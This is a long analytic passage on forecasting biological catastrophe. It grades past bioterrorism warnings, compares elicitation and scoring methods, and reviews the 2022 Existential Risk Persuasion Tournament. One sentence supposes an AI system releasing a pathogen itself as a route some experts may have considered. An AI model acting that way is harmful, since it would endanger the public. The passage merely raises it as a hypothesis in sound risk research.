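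The stakes are also a poor guide to what the two men believed. Someone who accepts an even bet for money should think they have at least a 50% chance of winning. A 50% chance over the 18 years from 2002 is about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of an event in the roughly three and a half years left when Pinker accepted was only about 13%, so someone who fully shared Rees's original view could have taken Pinker's side. Rees said he fervently hoped to lose, and he probably cared more about drawing attention to the danger than about the odds.

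### How to grade a forecast of a single event

Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on weapons policy, suggested with about a year left on the five-year estimates in Lugar's survey that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the estimates to be valid. This is a common mistake, because an expert who correctly puts the chance of an attack at 10% will still see none nine times out of ten.

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If nothing happens, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. If the event happens, they score 0.81 and 0.25. Averaging these scores over hundreds of questions identifies good forecasters. The score on a single question can mislead, because someone who always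 forecasts 0% gets a perfect score until a disaster happens.

For one-off events, it is better to compare the probabilities that forecasters gave to the actual outcome. Suppose one forecaster gave a 50% chance of an attack within five years, another gave 2%, and no attack occurred. The first gave this outcome a probability of 50% and the second gave it 98%, so the evidence favours the second by a factor of 98/50, or 1.96. Someone who initially thought the two were equally likely to be right should now put about 66% on the second. The forecasters' Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.0004, a 625-fold difference that greatly overstates the strength of this evidence.

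An attack would have changed the odds much more than the absence of one did. The first forecaster gave an attack a 50% chance and the second gave it 2%, so it would have favoured the first by a factor of 25. Sceptics can therefore lose credibility much faster than pessimists. Under the same two forecasts, it would take more than 20 years without an attack to favour the sceptic by 20 to 1. If the forecasts were 10% and 1%, it would take more than 150 years.

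| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Probability | Chance it gave to what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar, median | Major biological terrorist attack | 2010 | 10% | 90% |
| Lugar, median | Major biological terrorist attack | 2015 | 20% | 80% |
| Lugar, average | Major biological terrorist attack | 2015 | 32.6% | 67% |
| Graham–Talent commission | Terrorist use of a weapon of mass destruction | 2013 | Over 50% | Under 50% |
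| Metaculus, median | Attack with an engineered virus | 2020 | 32% | 68% |
| Metaculus, median | Reported theft of an agent in the US | 2020 | 15% | 85% |
| Metaculus, median | Attack on crops or livestock | 2020 | 5% | 95% |

Only the commission thought the actual outcome was less likely than not. Some individual experts did far worse than their group. The four in Lugar's survey who said 97% or more gave at most a 3% chance to the quiet decade that followed, while the three who said less than 4% gave it a chance more than 30 times as high.

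Booker and colleagues judged the experts more harshly, concluding that their predictive ability was poor and that the vast majority should not have answered above 10%. They calculated that four successive five-year periods without an attack had a 52% chance if an expert's answer of 15% was right, and a 4% chance if an answer of 55% was right. Their conclusion seems too strong, because an outcome with a 52% chance does not discredit the 15% answer, and the experts forecast five and ten years ahead, not twenty. Another of their calculations supports a milder conclusion. As an illustration, they updated the answers to the five-year nuclear question to account for the absence of an attack, and the average estimate fell only from 16.4% to 12.8%.

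### The sceptics' record

Of the sceptics, Pinker took the clearest risk of being wrong, because he accepted a specific event, number of casualties and date. His argument was mostly about deliberate harm, but he came close to losing because of a possible accident. If the 1977 flu was an accidental release, that also weakens his claim that such an event had never happened.

Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, argued in the years after 2001 that US officials had greatly exaggerated the bioterrorist threat. He pointed out that official estimates of the number of countries with offensive biological programmes had fallen by a quarter to a third from a peak of 13 in 2001. He also compared what terrorist groups had achieved with what officials said they could do. Readers could check these claims against the evidence at the time. His view that the threat was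 exaggerated is harder to test as a forecast, because it has no deadline and is compatible with an annual risk of 1% or of one in a million. The years without a major attack are consistent with his view, but also with Lugar's median.

In 2009 the political scientist John Mueller estimated the odds of a terrorist group carrying out a nuclear attack at about one in a million, by imagining that it faced 20 obstacles, each with a 50% chance of stopping it. Matthew Bunn of Harvard had used a similar kind of model in 2006 and got 29% over ten years. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because Mueller's was for a single group's attempt and Bunn's was for the whole world. The decade passed without a nuclear terrorist attack. If Mueller's reasoning implied a negligible risk for that period, this favours his view over Bunn's by a factor of only 1.4, whereas one attack would have all but ruled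 it out.

The sceptics were right about the outcome, and those who said that terrorists had shown little ability to cause mass casualties with disease appear to have been right about the reason. Most sceptics gave no numerical estimate, so the accuracy of their forecasts can't be measured.

### What the failures show together

Counting each failed warning as a separate failure overstates the evidence. The warnings with deadlines of 2010, 2013 and 2015 cover overlapping years, so the same lack of attacks makes all three look wrong. The Metaculus questions add only a few more years, so the record is closer to one 20-year observation than to half a dozen independent tests.

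A forecast of a 50% chance of a major attack every five years implied a 6% chance of no major attack from 2005 to 2025. Lugar's median expert estimate, 10% every five years, implied a 66% chance, and a forecast of 2% every five years implied 92%. Claims that a major attack was more likely than not within five years have therefore done badly, and a new claim of that kind deserves a heavy discount unless it explains what has changed. Claims of a few percent a year are consistent with the record, and the failed warnings are almost no evidence against the Forecasting Research Institute's estimate of 0.3% a year.

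Newspapers and politicians repeat the alarming warnings, so the ones people remember are more pessimistic than the average opinion of the time. Lugar published his survey to build support for programmes to secure weapons, and he said that it was not a scientific poll. None of his experts thought that their own country was spending too much on preventing proliferation, and 79% thought it was spending too little. This doesn't mean that they inflated their estimates, but a group with that view has little reason to keep them low.

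COVID-19 could reverse much of this assessment. If it came from a laboratory accident, Rees gave an accurate warning 18 years in advance, and by the arithmetic above, one correct warning of an event that large outweighs several decades without one. That would vindicate warnings about accidents, which Lugar's question and the commission's prediction left out, but not warnings about terrorists.

### Whether the warnings prevented attacks

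Defenders of the warnings can argue that they helped prevent attacks. After 2001, governments spent billions of dollars a year on biodefence, tightened laboratory rules and watched terrorist groups more closely. If these measures stopped an attack, the warning was correct when it was made. This argument is reasonable, but anyone can use it to excuse any failed prediction, so it needs evidence beyond the absence of attacks.

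Successful prevention should leave traces, such as arrests of people with real laboratory skills, seized cultures, attempted thefts and abandoned workshops. A discovery after 2005 like that of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme would support the argument that prevention worked. The public record contains little such evidence, and the Metaculus question about a reported theft resolved as "no". Governments may have kept some cases secret, so court records and declassified intelligence files would be the best test.

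The location of the defences provides a second test. The commission's warning covered the whole world, but American spending was much larger than that of most countries. If American defences were the main reason there were so few attacks, attackers should have turned to countries with weaker defences, unless they cared only about the United States. The type of spending also matters. Vaccines, drug stockpiles and disease surveillance reduce deaths after an attack, but they do little to stop someone from trying. If they were the reason for the low death toll, there should be a record of serious attacks that caused few deaths.

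The response to the warnings may also have increased the danger. Leitenberg argued that US biodefence work after 2001 added to the risk of proliferation. More laboratories and trained staff mean more people with access to dangerous material, and the FBI's main suspect in the anthrax letters had such access. Without data on attempts, it is hard to know whether the extra spending reduced the risk on balance.

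Forecasters can make such warnings easier to check by giving two probabilities in advance, one if governments adopt a named measure by a certain date and one if they don't. Critics could then grade the one that applied. The Graham–Talent commission gave only the second probability and never specified what would count as acting decisively.

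## How probabilities of rare and sensitive events are elicited

Forecasts of biological catastrophe are harder to elicit than forecasts of elections. The probability may be 0.1% or 0.001%, and people judge such small probabilities badly. Forecasters' reasoning may also help an attacker, since someone who argues well that an attack would fail has to identify the most important obstacles. Most safeguards against this prevent forecasters from sharing what they know, which most methods for improving the estimates require.

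### Asking for very small numbers

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) says that people give a tiny probability too much weight when a question draws their attention to it, and otherwise tend to ignore it. Asking people about a rare disaster may therefore raise their estimates of its probability.

During its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, it first listed ten events of known frequency, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime), and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

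The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered, and it doesn't show which answer is better. A percentage box suggests numbers between 1 and 99, while a list that goes down to 1 in 10 million suggests tiny ones. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee guessed that the format affected the tournament's own participants less, because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would turn the 0.3% in the institute's 2025 survey into 0.03%, a bigger change than the fivefold rise the experts expected from a model that matches top virologists. The employee called low-probability forecasting "very little studied", and *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better methods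 for it among the institute's research aims. Survey designers could meanwhile ask half of their experts each way and publish both medians.

A logarithmic scale gives every tenfold change in probability the same length, so it separates 0.1% from 0.01%, which nearly coincide on a line from 0% to 100%. *The Improbability Scale* proposes taking −log₁₀ of the probability and comparing the result with familiar events. Being struck by lightning in a given year scores 5.4, a royal flush in a five-card deal 5.8, and a Powerball jackpot 8.1. An annual risk of 0.3% scores 2.5, about the same as the chance that a stranger's birthday is tomorrow. A forecaster who finds that comparison absurd has a reason to revise the estimate, but the choice of comparisons can also push estimates up or down.

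Experts can also be asked for frequencies, such as "3 in 1,000", instead of probabilities, but experiments disagree on which format people understand better. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reports that earlier research favoured frequencies, while a 2009 study of weather forecasts found that people understood probabilities better. Experts can also struggle to produce frequencies for rare events. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes Dutch cancer specialists who found it almost impossible to imagine 100 patients with a rare cancer and certain other characteristics. Similarly, an epidemic expert giving a frequency out of 1,000 for next year would have to imagine 1,000 versions of that year. The cancer specialists also disliked a plain probability scale marked 0, 0.5 and 1, which seemed to encourage them to space their answers neatly.

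Forecasters can also fix the probability and estimate the outcome. For example, they can name the death toll that they think has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded, instead of estimating the chance of more than 100,000 deaths. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend this approach, along with practice at judging probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds where forecasters can learn the true answer. None of these experiments tested whether a format makes forecasts of rare events more accurate.

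### Splitting the question

A forecaster can avoid judging a tiny probability directly by splitting the event into steps. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI gains some dangerous ability next year, a 1% chance of an epidemic if it does and a 0.1% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of an epidemic is then 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.28%. A colleague who disagrees can say which of the three inputs they dispute. Karger and colleagues call this method a conditional tree and expect it to slow the "descent" of compound events into tiny probabilities.

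Splitting an event into parts can also inflate its total probability. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory predicts that people will give an event a lower probability than the sum they give to its parts. Someone might put a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, then put epidemics caused by accidents, states and terrorists at 0.2% each, for a total of 0.6%. The forecaster has to change at least one of these estimates, though the discrepancy doesn't show whether 0.3% or 0.6% is nearer the truth. Such consistency checks are especially useful for rare events because the outcome is unlikely to show forecasters their mistakes.

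### Rounds of anonymous feedback

In a Delphi study, such as the 2015 one on biological attacks, experts see an anonymous summary before revising their answers. The anonymity is meant to stop junior members from deferring to well-known colleagues. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion between two private estimates. The organisers then combine the second estimates mathematically, so the group doesn't have to agree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses this protocol and asks for a most likely value with an interval around it.

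Discussion can expose a misread question or an arithmetic mistake, but it doesn't reliably settle deep disagreements about rare events. The experts in the 2015 study still disagreed widely after feedback. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, although the organisers paid people for persuading others. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the question by then, and another wished for calls instead of comment threads. The tournament is therefore weak evidence that better discussion would also fail.

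### Scoring forecasts without a known outcome

The Brier score, the usual scoring rule, is poorly suited to small probabilities. If an epidemic happens, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.98 and one who said 0.01% scores 0.9998, nearly the same penalty, though their forecasts differ by a factor of 100. A logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them at −4.6 and −9.2. A forecaster who said 0% scores minus infinity, which later forecasts can't offset. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer the logarithmic rule because it separates small probabilities. They reject proposals to penalize underestimates of catastrophe more than overestimates, since forecasters would then exaggerate, and argue that policymakers should weigh the harm from each kind of error after they receive honest forecasts.

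The logarithmic rule still needs an outcome, and a question about 2100 won't have one for decades. Reciprocal scoring replaces the outcome with other people's forecasts. The organiser divides good forecasters into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close they come to the median of the other team. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, model a forecaster's payoff as

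U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e).

Here f is the person's forecast, θ is the truth, f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts and C(e) is the cost of effort e. The constants α and π measure how much the person cares about the truth and about the prize. Each person has one piece of evidence about θ that is right on average. They expect the others' evidence to be right on average too, so their best guess of θ is also their best guess of the others' forecasts. They therefore do best by forecasting honestly, and they put in more effort when the prize is larger.

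This method can fail if everyone expects the others to type 0 without thinking, because typing 0 then wins the prize. The paper's remedy is to include at least one person whom everyone expects to work hard. Friends on opposite teams could also collude, so the teams have to be anonymous. A more serious problem for rare events is that the method assumes people's evidence is right on average. The percentage and "1 in X" answers about extinction differed 750,000-fold, so at least one format produced an enormous shared error. Forecasters who shared such an error could predict one another perfectly and all be wrong. The paper argues that people with strong track records are well calibrated, but they earned those records mostly on far more likely events.

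The method did well in a randomised test in June 2021, in which 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers offered $100 to the most accurate forecasters in one group (the accuracy group) and to those closest to a panel of superforecasters in another (the reciprocal group). A third group could win only by lottery. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61). The 17 superforecasters in the study beat all three groups on both measures, although their lead over the accuracy group on the second could be due to chance.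 The test is good evidence that asking people to predict experts' forecasts can replace asking them to predict outcomes on ordinary short-term questions, but none of the ten questions concerned a rare event.

The tournament also measured how well participants predicted one another's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. They may have had better judgement, or they may only have known what most participants thought.

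Waiting for outcomes is slower but gives firmer evidence. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, graded forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, also a rare event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says questions resolving by 2030 will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-run risk.

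### Combining the answers

Researchers also have to choose how to combine many answers into one. Suppose five experts put the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, while the arithmetic mean is about 2.3%.

The geometric mean of odds converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability, here about 0.08%. The three rules give results that differ 28-fold on the same answers, and they react differently when one person changes their answer.

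| Rule | Original answers | Lowest becomes 1 in a billion | Highest becomes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.3% | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.09% |

The geometric mean of odds gives a confident sceptic as much influence as a confident pessimist. In a group of five, one person who enters "1 in a billion" instead of "1 in a million" cuts the group's estimate to about a quarter, even if they never thought about the difference.

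The best rule for combining experts' estimates depends on how the estimates arose. If each expert has an equal chance of being the one who is right, the chance of an epidemic next year is the arithmetic mean, which is also the figure to use for calculating expected deaths. If every expert is making a rough guess at the same number and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean makes more sense. The median is a reasonable compromise for headlines. Studies should publish the individual estimates so that readers can combine them in their own way.

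A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean of a group's answers zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that 3% to 6% of the answers it analysed from the 2022 tournament were zeros, at least two-thirds of them from superforecasters. It leaves them out of its averages, which avoids the problem but removes the most sceptical forecasters and so raises the group's estimate.

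### When the reasoning is hazardous

An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), Gregory Lewis and colleagues argue that dangerous information, more than dangerous material, is becoming the main security concern in biology. They recommend anticipating hazards before starting research, considering how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors.

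Forecasting also creates information hazards. An attacker learns nothing from an estimate of 0.3% a year, but might learn something from a persuasive explanation of why the risk isn't 3%. Conditional trees make this worse because they are designed to find the steps on which the outcome depends. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock list information hazards among their ten challenges for forecasting tournaments and call for criteria to screen questions.

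The simplest way to protect sensitive information is to ask about outcomes instead of methods. The institute's surveys ask about deaths and damage. Righetti defines his danger thresholds partly by the result of a hypothetical trial in which an AI system lets an additional 10% of science graduates complete a laboratory task, so readers can estimate the consequences without knowing how the graduates completed it. He also published a web calculator that lets readers check his arithmetic and replace his inputs with their own.

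Other studies limit who sees the material. The Virology Capabilities Test withholds its full question set from the public because troubleshooting advice that helps vaccine researchers could also help someone making a weapon. Organisers can confine discussion to a vetted panel, publish only the panel's numerical estimates and have a biosecurity specialist read the report before release. Governments go further and classify the analysis. The US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment was classified, and the National Academies published an unclassified critique of it in 2008.

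### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check an assessment's reasoning if it is withheld. The National Academies found serious shortcomings in the 2006 assessment that readers could hardly have discovered from its conclusions alone. Lewis and colleagues discuss a similar problem in laboratory science. In 2013 researchers announced what they believed was a new type of a known toxin, and withheld its genetic sequence because they thought no existing antitoxin would work against it. Other laboratories later tested the toxin and found that an existing antitoxin did work. Withholding the sequence was a sensible precaution given what the researchers believed, but it made their mistake harder for others to find.

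Secrecy also keeps forecasters from correcting one another. The paper on reciprocal scoring addresses the concern that a forecaster with rare evidence will leave it out of their forecast because the other team won't know it. It argues that in a team of 50, where each member has a 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that everyone misses it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%. By the same calculation, the chance in a vetted panel of eight is 0.9^8, or 43%.

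The third drawback is that nobody can test a confident claim. An expert who says that the risk is 5% a year, for reasons too dangerous to explain, may have important evidence or may be overconfident, and the public can't tell which. A vetted panel could help by answering the same question before and after seeing the evidence and publishing both medians. If the estimate rose from 0.3% to 2%, readers would learn that the evidence had persuaded people who started out unconvinced. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls for tiered disclosure, in which different audiences see different amounts of detail. This would at least let regulators and independent evaluators check what the public can't.

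### Language models as simulated experts

Few people know both AI and biological weapons well, so some researchers propose using language models to supplement expert panels. The *Methodology* paper, which worked mainly on cyberattacks, explores using models as estimators once their answers have been validated against those of human experts. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that the best models are gradually approaching superforecasters in accuracy, but acknowledge that flawed methods cast doubt on the early studies.

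Using AI models as simulated experts would help with parts of this problem. A model can answer the same question a thousand times, in percentages and in odds, with no memory of its earlier answers, so researchers could measure the effect of wording far more cheaply than with people. It could also work through sensitive material on a secure computer, which would avoid the risk of a panel member repeating it.

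Matching human experts is a weak test in this field because nobody knows whether the experts are right. A model may also have read the institute's 0.3% in its training data and repeat it as though it were an independent estimate. A hundred virologists simulated by one model share the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people, and the narrow interval around their median would mislead readers. Safety filters may also make a model refuse the questions or answer them vaguely. For now, models are probably better used to check human forecasts for inconsistencies, such as probabilities for parts of a risk that add up to more than the probability given for the whole.

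## The 2022 tournament on engineered pandemics

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament combined many of these techniques. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, biological threats or long-run risk in general. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that he and Philip Tetlock had looked for a systematic survey of such risks after COVID-19 began and found none. Many people cited Ord's numbers, which are one person's judgement.

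### Four stages and two private surveys

Participants first made their forecasts alone. The organisers then put them on teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage they merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other, and in the fourth each team read other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and the organisers asked for written reasons each time. Each team also compiled a wiki with the strongest case for its median forecast and arguments for higher and lower ones. Everyone answered the main questions about long-run risk, plus a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events.

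Nobody can score the questions about 2100 for decades, so the institute rewarded accurate forecasts of nearer events, arguments that persuaded others, and accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts, as in reciprocal scoring. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog review of the results, argues that bad incentives probably don't explain the low estimates of extinction, since most of the money rewarded other things. That seems right, but it means participants had little reason besides honesty and pride to answer the long-run questions carefully.

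Fourteen of the tournament's questions concerned biology, and the most severe outcome among them was a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. The organisers feared that written arguments about worse outcomes would create information hazards, so they asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, without collecting reasons. The most quoted biological results therefore come from questions that participants never debated on the platform or explained in writing.

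### Where the two groups disagreed

The table gives the median probabilities by 2100 that the organisers report in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The first two rows come from the last stage of the tournament and the other four from the survey that followed it.

| Outcome by 2100 | Pathogen | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
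| More than 1% of humanity dies within five years | Natural | 3.63% | 8.14% | 2.2 |
| More than 1% of humanity dies within five years | Engineered | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Catastrophe: at least 10% of humanity dies within five years | Natural | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 |
| Catastrophe: at least 10% of humanity dies within five years | Engineered | 0.8% | 3% | 3.75 |
| Extinction: fewer than 5,000 people remain | Natural | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |
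| Extinction: fewer than 5,000 people remain | Engineered | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

"Natural" is shorthand for any pathogen that nobody has genetically engineered. Read literally, this includes an unmodified virus that someone released on purpose or let escape from a laboratory. The engineered rows therefore leave out some human-caused risk, but they include accidents with engineered pathogens.

The groups nearly agreed on natural catastrophe, the only row of the table in which the superforecasters gave the higher figure. The table only loosely supports Astral Codex Ten's conclusion that both groups could use past data well and disagreed only about things that had never happened. On epidemics that kill more than 1% of humanity, which have historical precedent, the experts' median was more than twice the superforecasters', and the gap was almost the same for natural and engineered pathogens. The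 groups agreed on the 10% threshold, although Astral Codex Ten is unsure whether anything in recorded history would qualify, since the Black Death was spread over decades.

The hundredfold gap on engineered extinction is easier to understand in steps. A pathogen has to kill 1% of humanity before it can kill 10%, and 10% before it can kill almost everyone. Dividing each median by the one for the milder outcome gives a rough chance of getting from one step to the next. For the superforecasters, an engineered pathogen that kills 1% has a 20% chance of killing 10%, and one that kills 10% has a 1.25% chance of causing extinction. The experts' figures are 29% and 33%. The gap therefore splits into three factors:

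2.56 × 1.46 × 26.7 ≈ 100

Most of the disagreement comes from the last factor, because the groups were very far apart on whether a terrible engineered pandemic would leave survivors. They were fairly close on how likely such a pandemic is. By this rough arithmetic, the headline disagreement matters much less to someone worried about a pandemic with millions of deaths.

Astral Codex Ten's argument for the low figure is that even the worst pandemic might miss some remote islands or isolated tribes. Given this, a one in three chance of extinction after a catastrophe seems hard to defend unless the experts were imagining attackers who set out to kill everyone and could keep trying. Without their written reasons, it's impossible to tell whether they were.

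### An inconsistency in the experts' answers

Participants also forecast how many times biological weapons would be used by 2050 with at least 1,000 deaths each time. The median expert expected 3.4 such attacks, two by non-state actors and 1.4 by states. The superforecasters expected one of each. Two attacks by non-state actors in about 27 years would be a rate of roughly 7% a year. The absence of such attacks so far makes even 6% hard to believe, so the experts must have expected the rate to rise.

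The experts' median forecast was zero attacks killing at least 100,000 people, for states and non-state actors alike. Yet their median probability that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, by 2050 was 8%. The superforecasters' answers were more consistent. They expected 0.15 attacks killing at least 100,000 people by states and 0.038 by non-state actors, or about 0.19 in total, and gave a much lower probability, 1.5%, to an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity.

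Laboratory accidents could explain some of the gap, but the experts expected fewer of them than the superforecasters did (0.5 against 0.68 escapes with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050). The organisers suggest that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes, or may have been thinking of routes that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself. It also seems likely that some experts entered the most likely number of attacks instead of the expected number. Someone who thinks there is an 8% chance of one attack should enter 0.08, but may well enter 0.

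### The arguments each side wrote down

For natural pathogens, teams started from the past rate of epidemics killing over 1% of humanity within five years. They most often put it at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which several teams converted into a 20–24% chance by 2100. Both groups' medians were far lower, at about a sixth of that for the superforecasters and a little over a third for the experts. Teams usually justified a lower forecast by citing better medicine, including vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. Other teams pointed to more travel, ageing populations and changes in land use, which would raise the risk. One argued that many of the worst epidemics struck people with no earlier exposure, as smallpox did in the Americas, and that in a connected world only a new human pathogen could do the same. Teams often listed such points without weighing them, so it is hard to tell how they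 reached their final numbers.

History was less useful for questions about biological weapons. Forecasters disagreed about whether to count attempts and suspected uses, and most counted only events that would have met the question's threshold. This gave them a base rate of zero for nearly every weapons question.

Forecasters who gave higher estimates argued that technology would let more people make or modify pathogens, and several thought attack would be easier than defence. Some sceptics doubted that anyone could easily engineer a pathogen that was both lethal and contagious enough. Others doubted that anyone would want to use one, because biological weapons are costly and hard to aim, and have no record of working well. One forecaster wrote of "struggling to see the incentive for a state" when other weapons are available. Some participants replied that a country without nuclear weapons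 might want a deterrent, and that a few groups want indiscriminate killing.

The argument about incentives is a good reason to expect few attacks by states. It is a much weaker reason to expect few accidents, and it doesn't apply to people who want to kill everyone, who matter most for extinction risk.

### What months of debate changed

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that participants' forecasts converged only minimally, and calls this the project's most puzzling scientific question because the participants had exchanged millions of words.

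Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics fell by an order of magnitude, while the experts' rose slightly, widening the gap from roughly tenfold to a hundredfold. Both groups lowered their estimates of extinction from natural pandemics about tenfold, and their catastrophe estimates changed little. Oddly, the largest changes came on questions nobody had debated. The participants may have become more used to very small numbers over the four months, in which case their first answers partly reflected inexperience.

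Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their view, and do so more freely when nobody will check their forecasts for decades. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. They offer no similar evidence for pathogens.

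The format may also have been at fault. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought the persuasion was "spread too thinly over 59 questions". The organisers had asked people to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. Too few people gave both an early and a late forecast on the shorter-run questions for the organisers to measure convergence, which Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris as a flaw.

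The institute later tested whether more time would reduce disagreement. It brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the exercise and barely converged. Karger takes this as evidence against poor engagement as the explanation for the disagreement. But the institute had chosen people from the two extremes, who are probably the hardest to move. The exercise was also about AI, and nobody has run a similar one on engineered pandemics, where information hazards would make it harder.

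### Who the biorisk experts were

Only 14 of the 80 experts specialised in biological risk. Of these, eight were graduate students, four were policy researchers, two were medical doctors and one was a professor, with some in more than one role. Six worked on health security and one on synthetic biology. Seven of the 14 remained by the final survey, compared with 73 of the 89 superforecasters.

The median of seven answers is the fourth-highest, so the experts' 1% for engineered extinction is one person's answer. Even if the seven were a random sample of a larger field, the range from their second-lowest to their second-highest answer would contain the field's median only 87.5% of the time. A 95% interval must run from the lowest answer to the highest. The 0.85% for natural catastrophe comes from the same seven people, so its closeness to the superforecasters' 1% could easily be chance. The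 organisers checked whether dropouts caused the changes between the surveys and found the same pattern among people who answered both.

The experts weren't a random sample either. The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk and through a forum for effective altruism, a movement that prioritises such risks. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Asked about this in the comments on the version of the biorisk write-up that Williams co-wrote, the organisers said they would expect their experts to be more worried than people at a global health security conference.

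Another commenter argued that joining a months-long tournament about the end of the world is a stranger choice for a working scientist than for a superforecaster, so the scientists who join are probably more open to unusual ideas than their peers. This is plausible, though the organisers didn't test personality, and it would make the experts' estimates higher than those of their field as a whole. The estimates could still be accurate, since people who worry about a risk may also have studied it more.

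### What the forecasts assumed about AI

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. The biological questions did not mention AI, and the organisers' summary of the teams' arguments attributes the danger to "technology" in general, without mentioning a chatbot or design tool helping an attacker.

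The tournament had separate questions about extinction caused by AI, and the median forecasts were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A pandemic engineered with AI's help could fit either category, so participants may have counted it in one, both or neither. The results therefore can't show how much of the biological risk comes from AI.

The tournament's long-run biological forecasts presumably include some allowance for AI, so they aren't a baseline for a world without it. The median AI expert expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2060, both well before 2100. Someone who now expects such systems much sooner has more reason to raise the forecasts for 2030 than those for 2100. The institute contacted a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of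 GPT-4, and most kept their earlier views.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the average individual in either group was no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours simple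 rules.

The experts did better on AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

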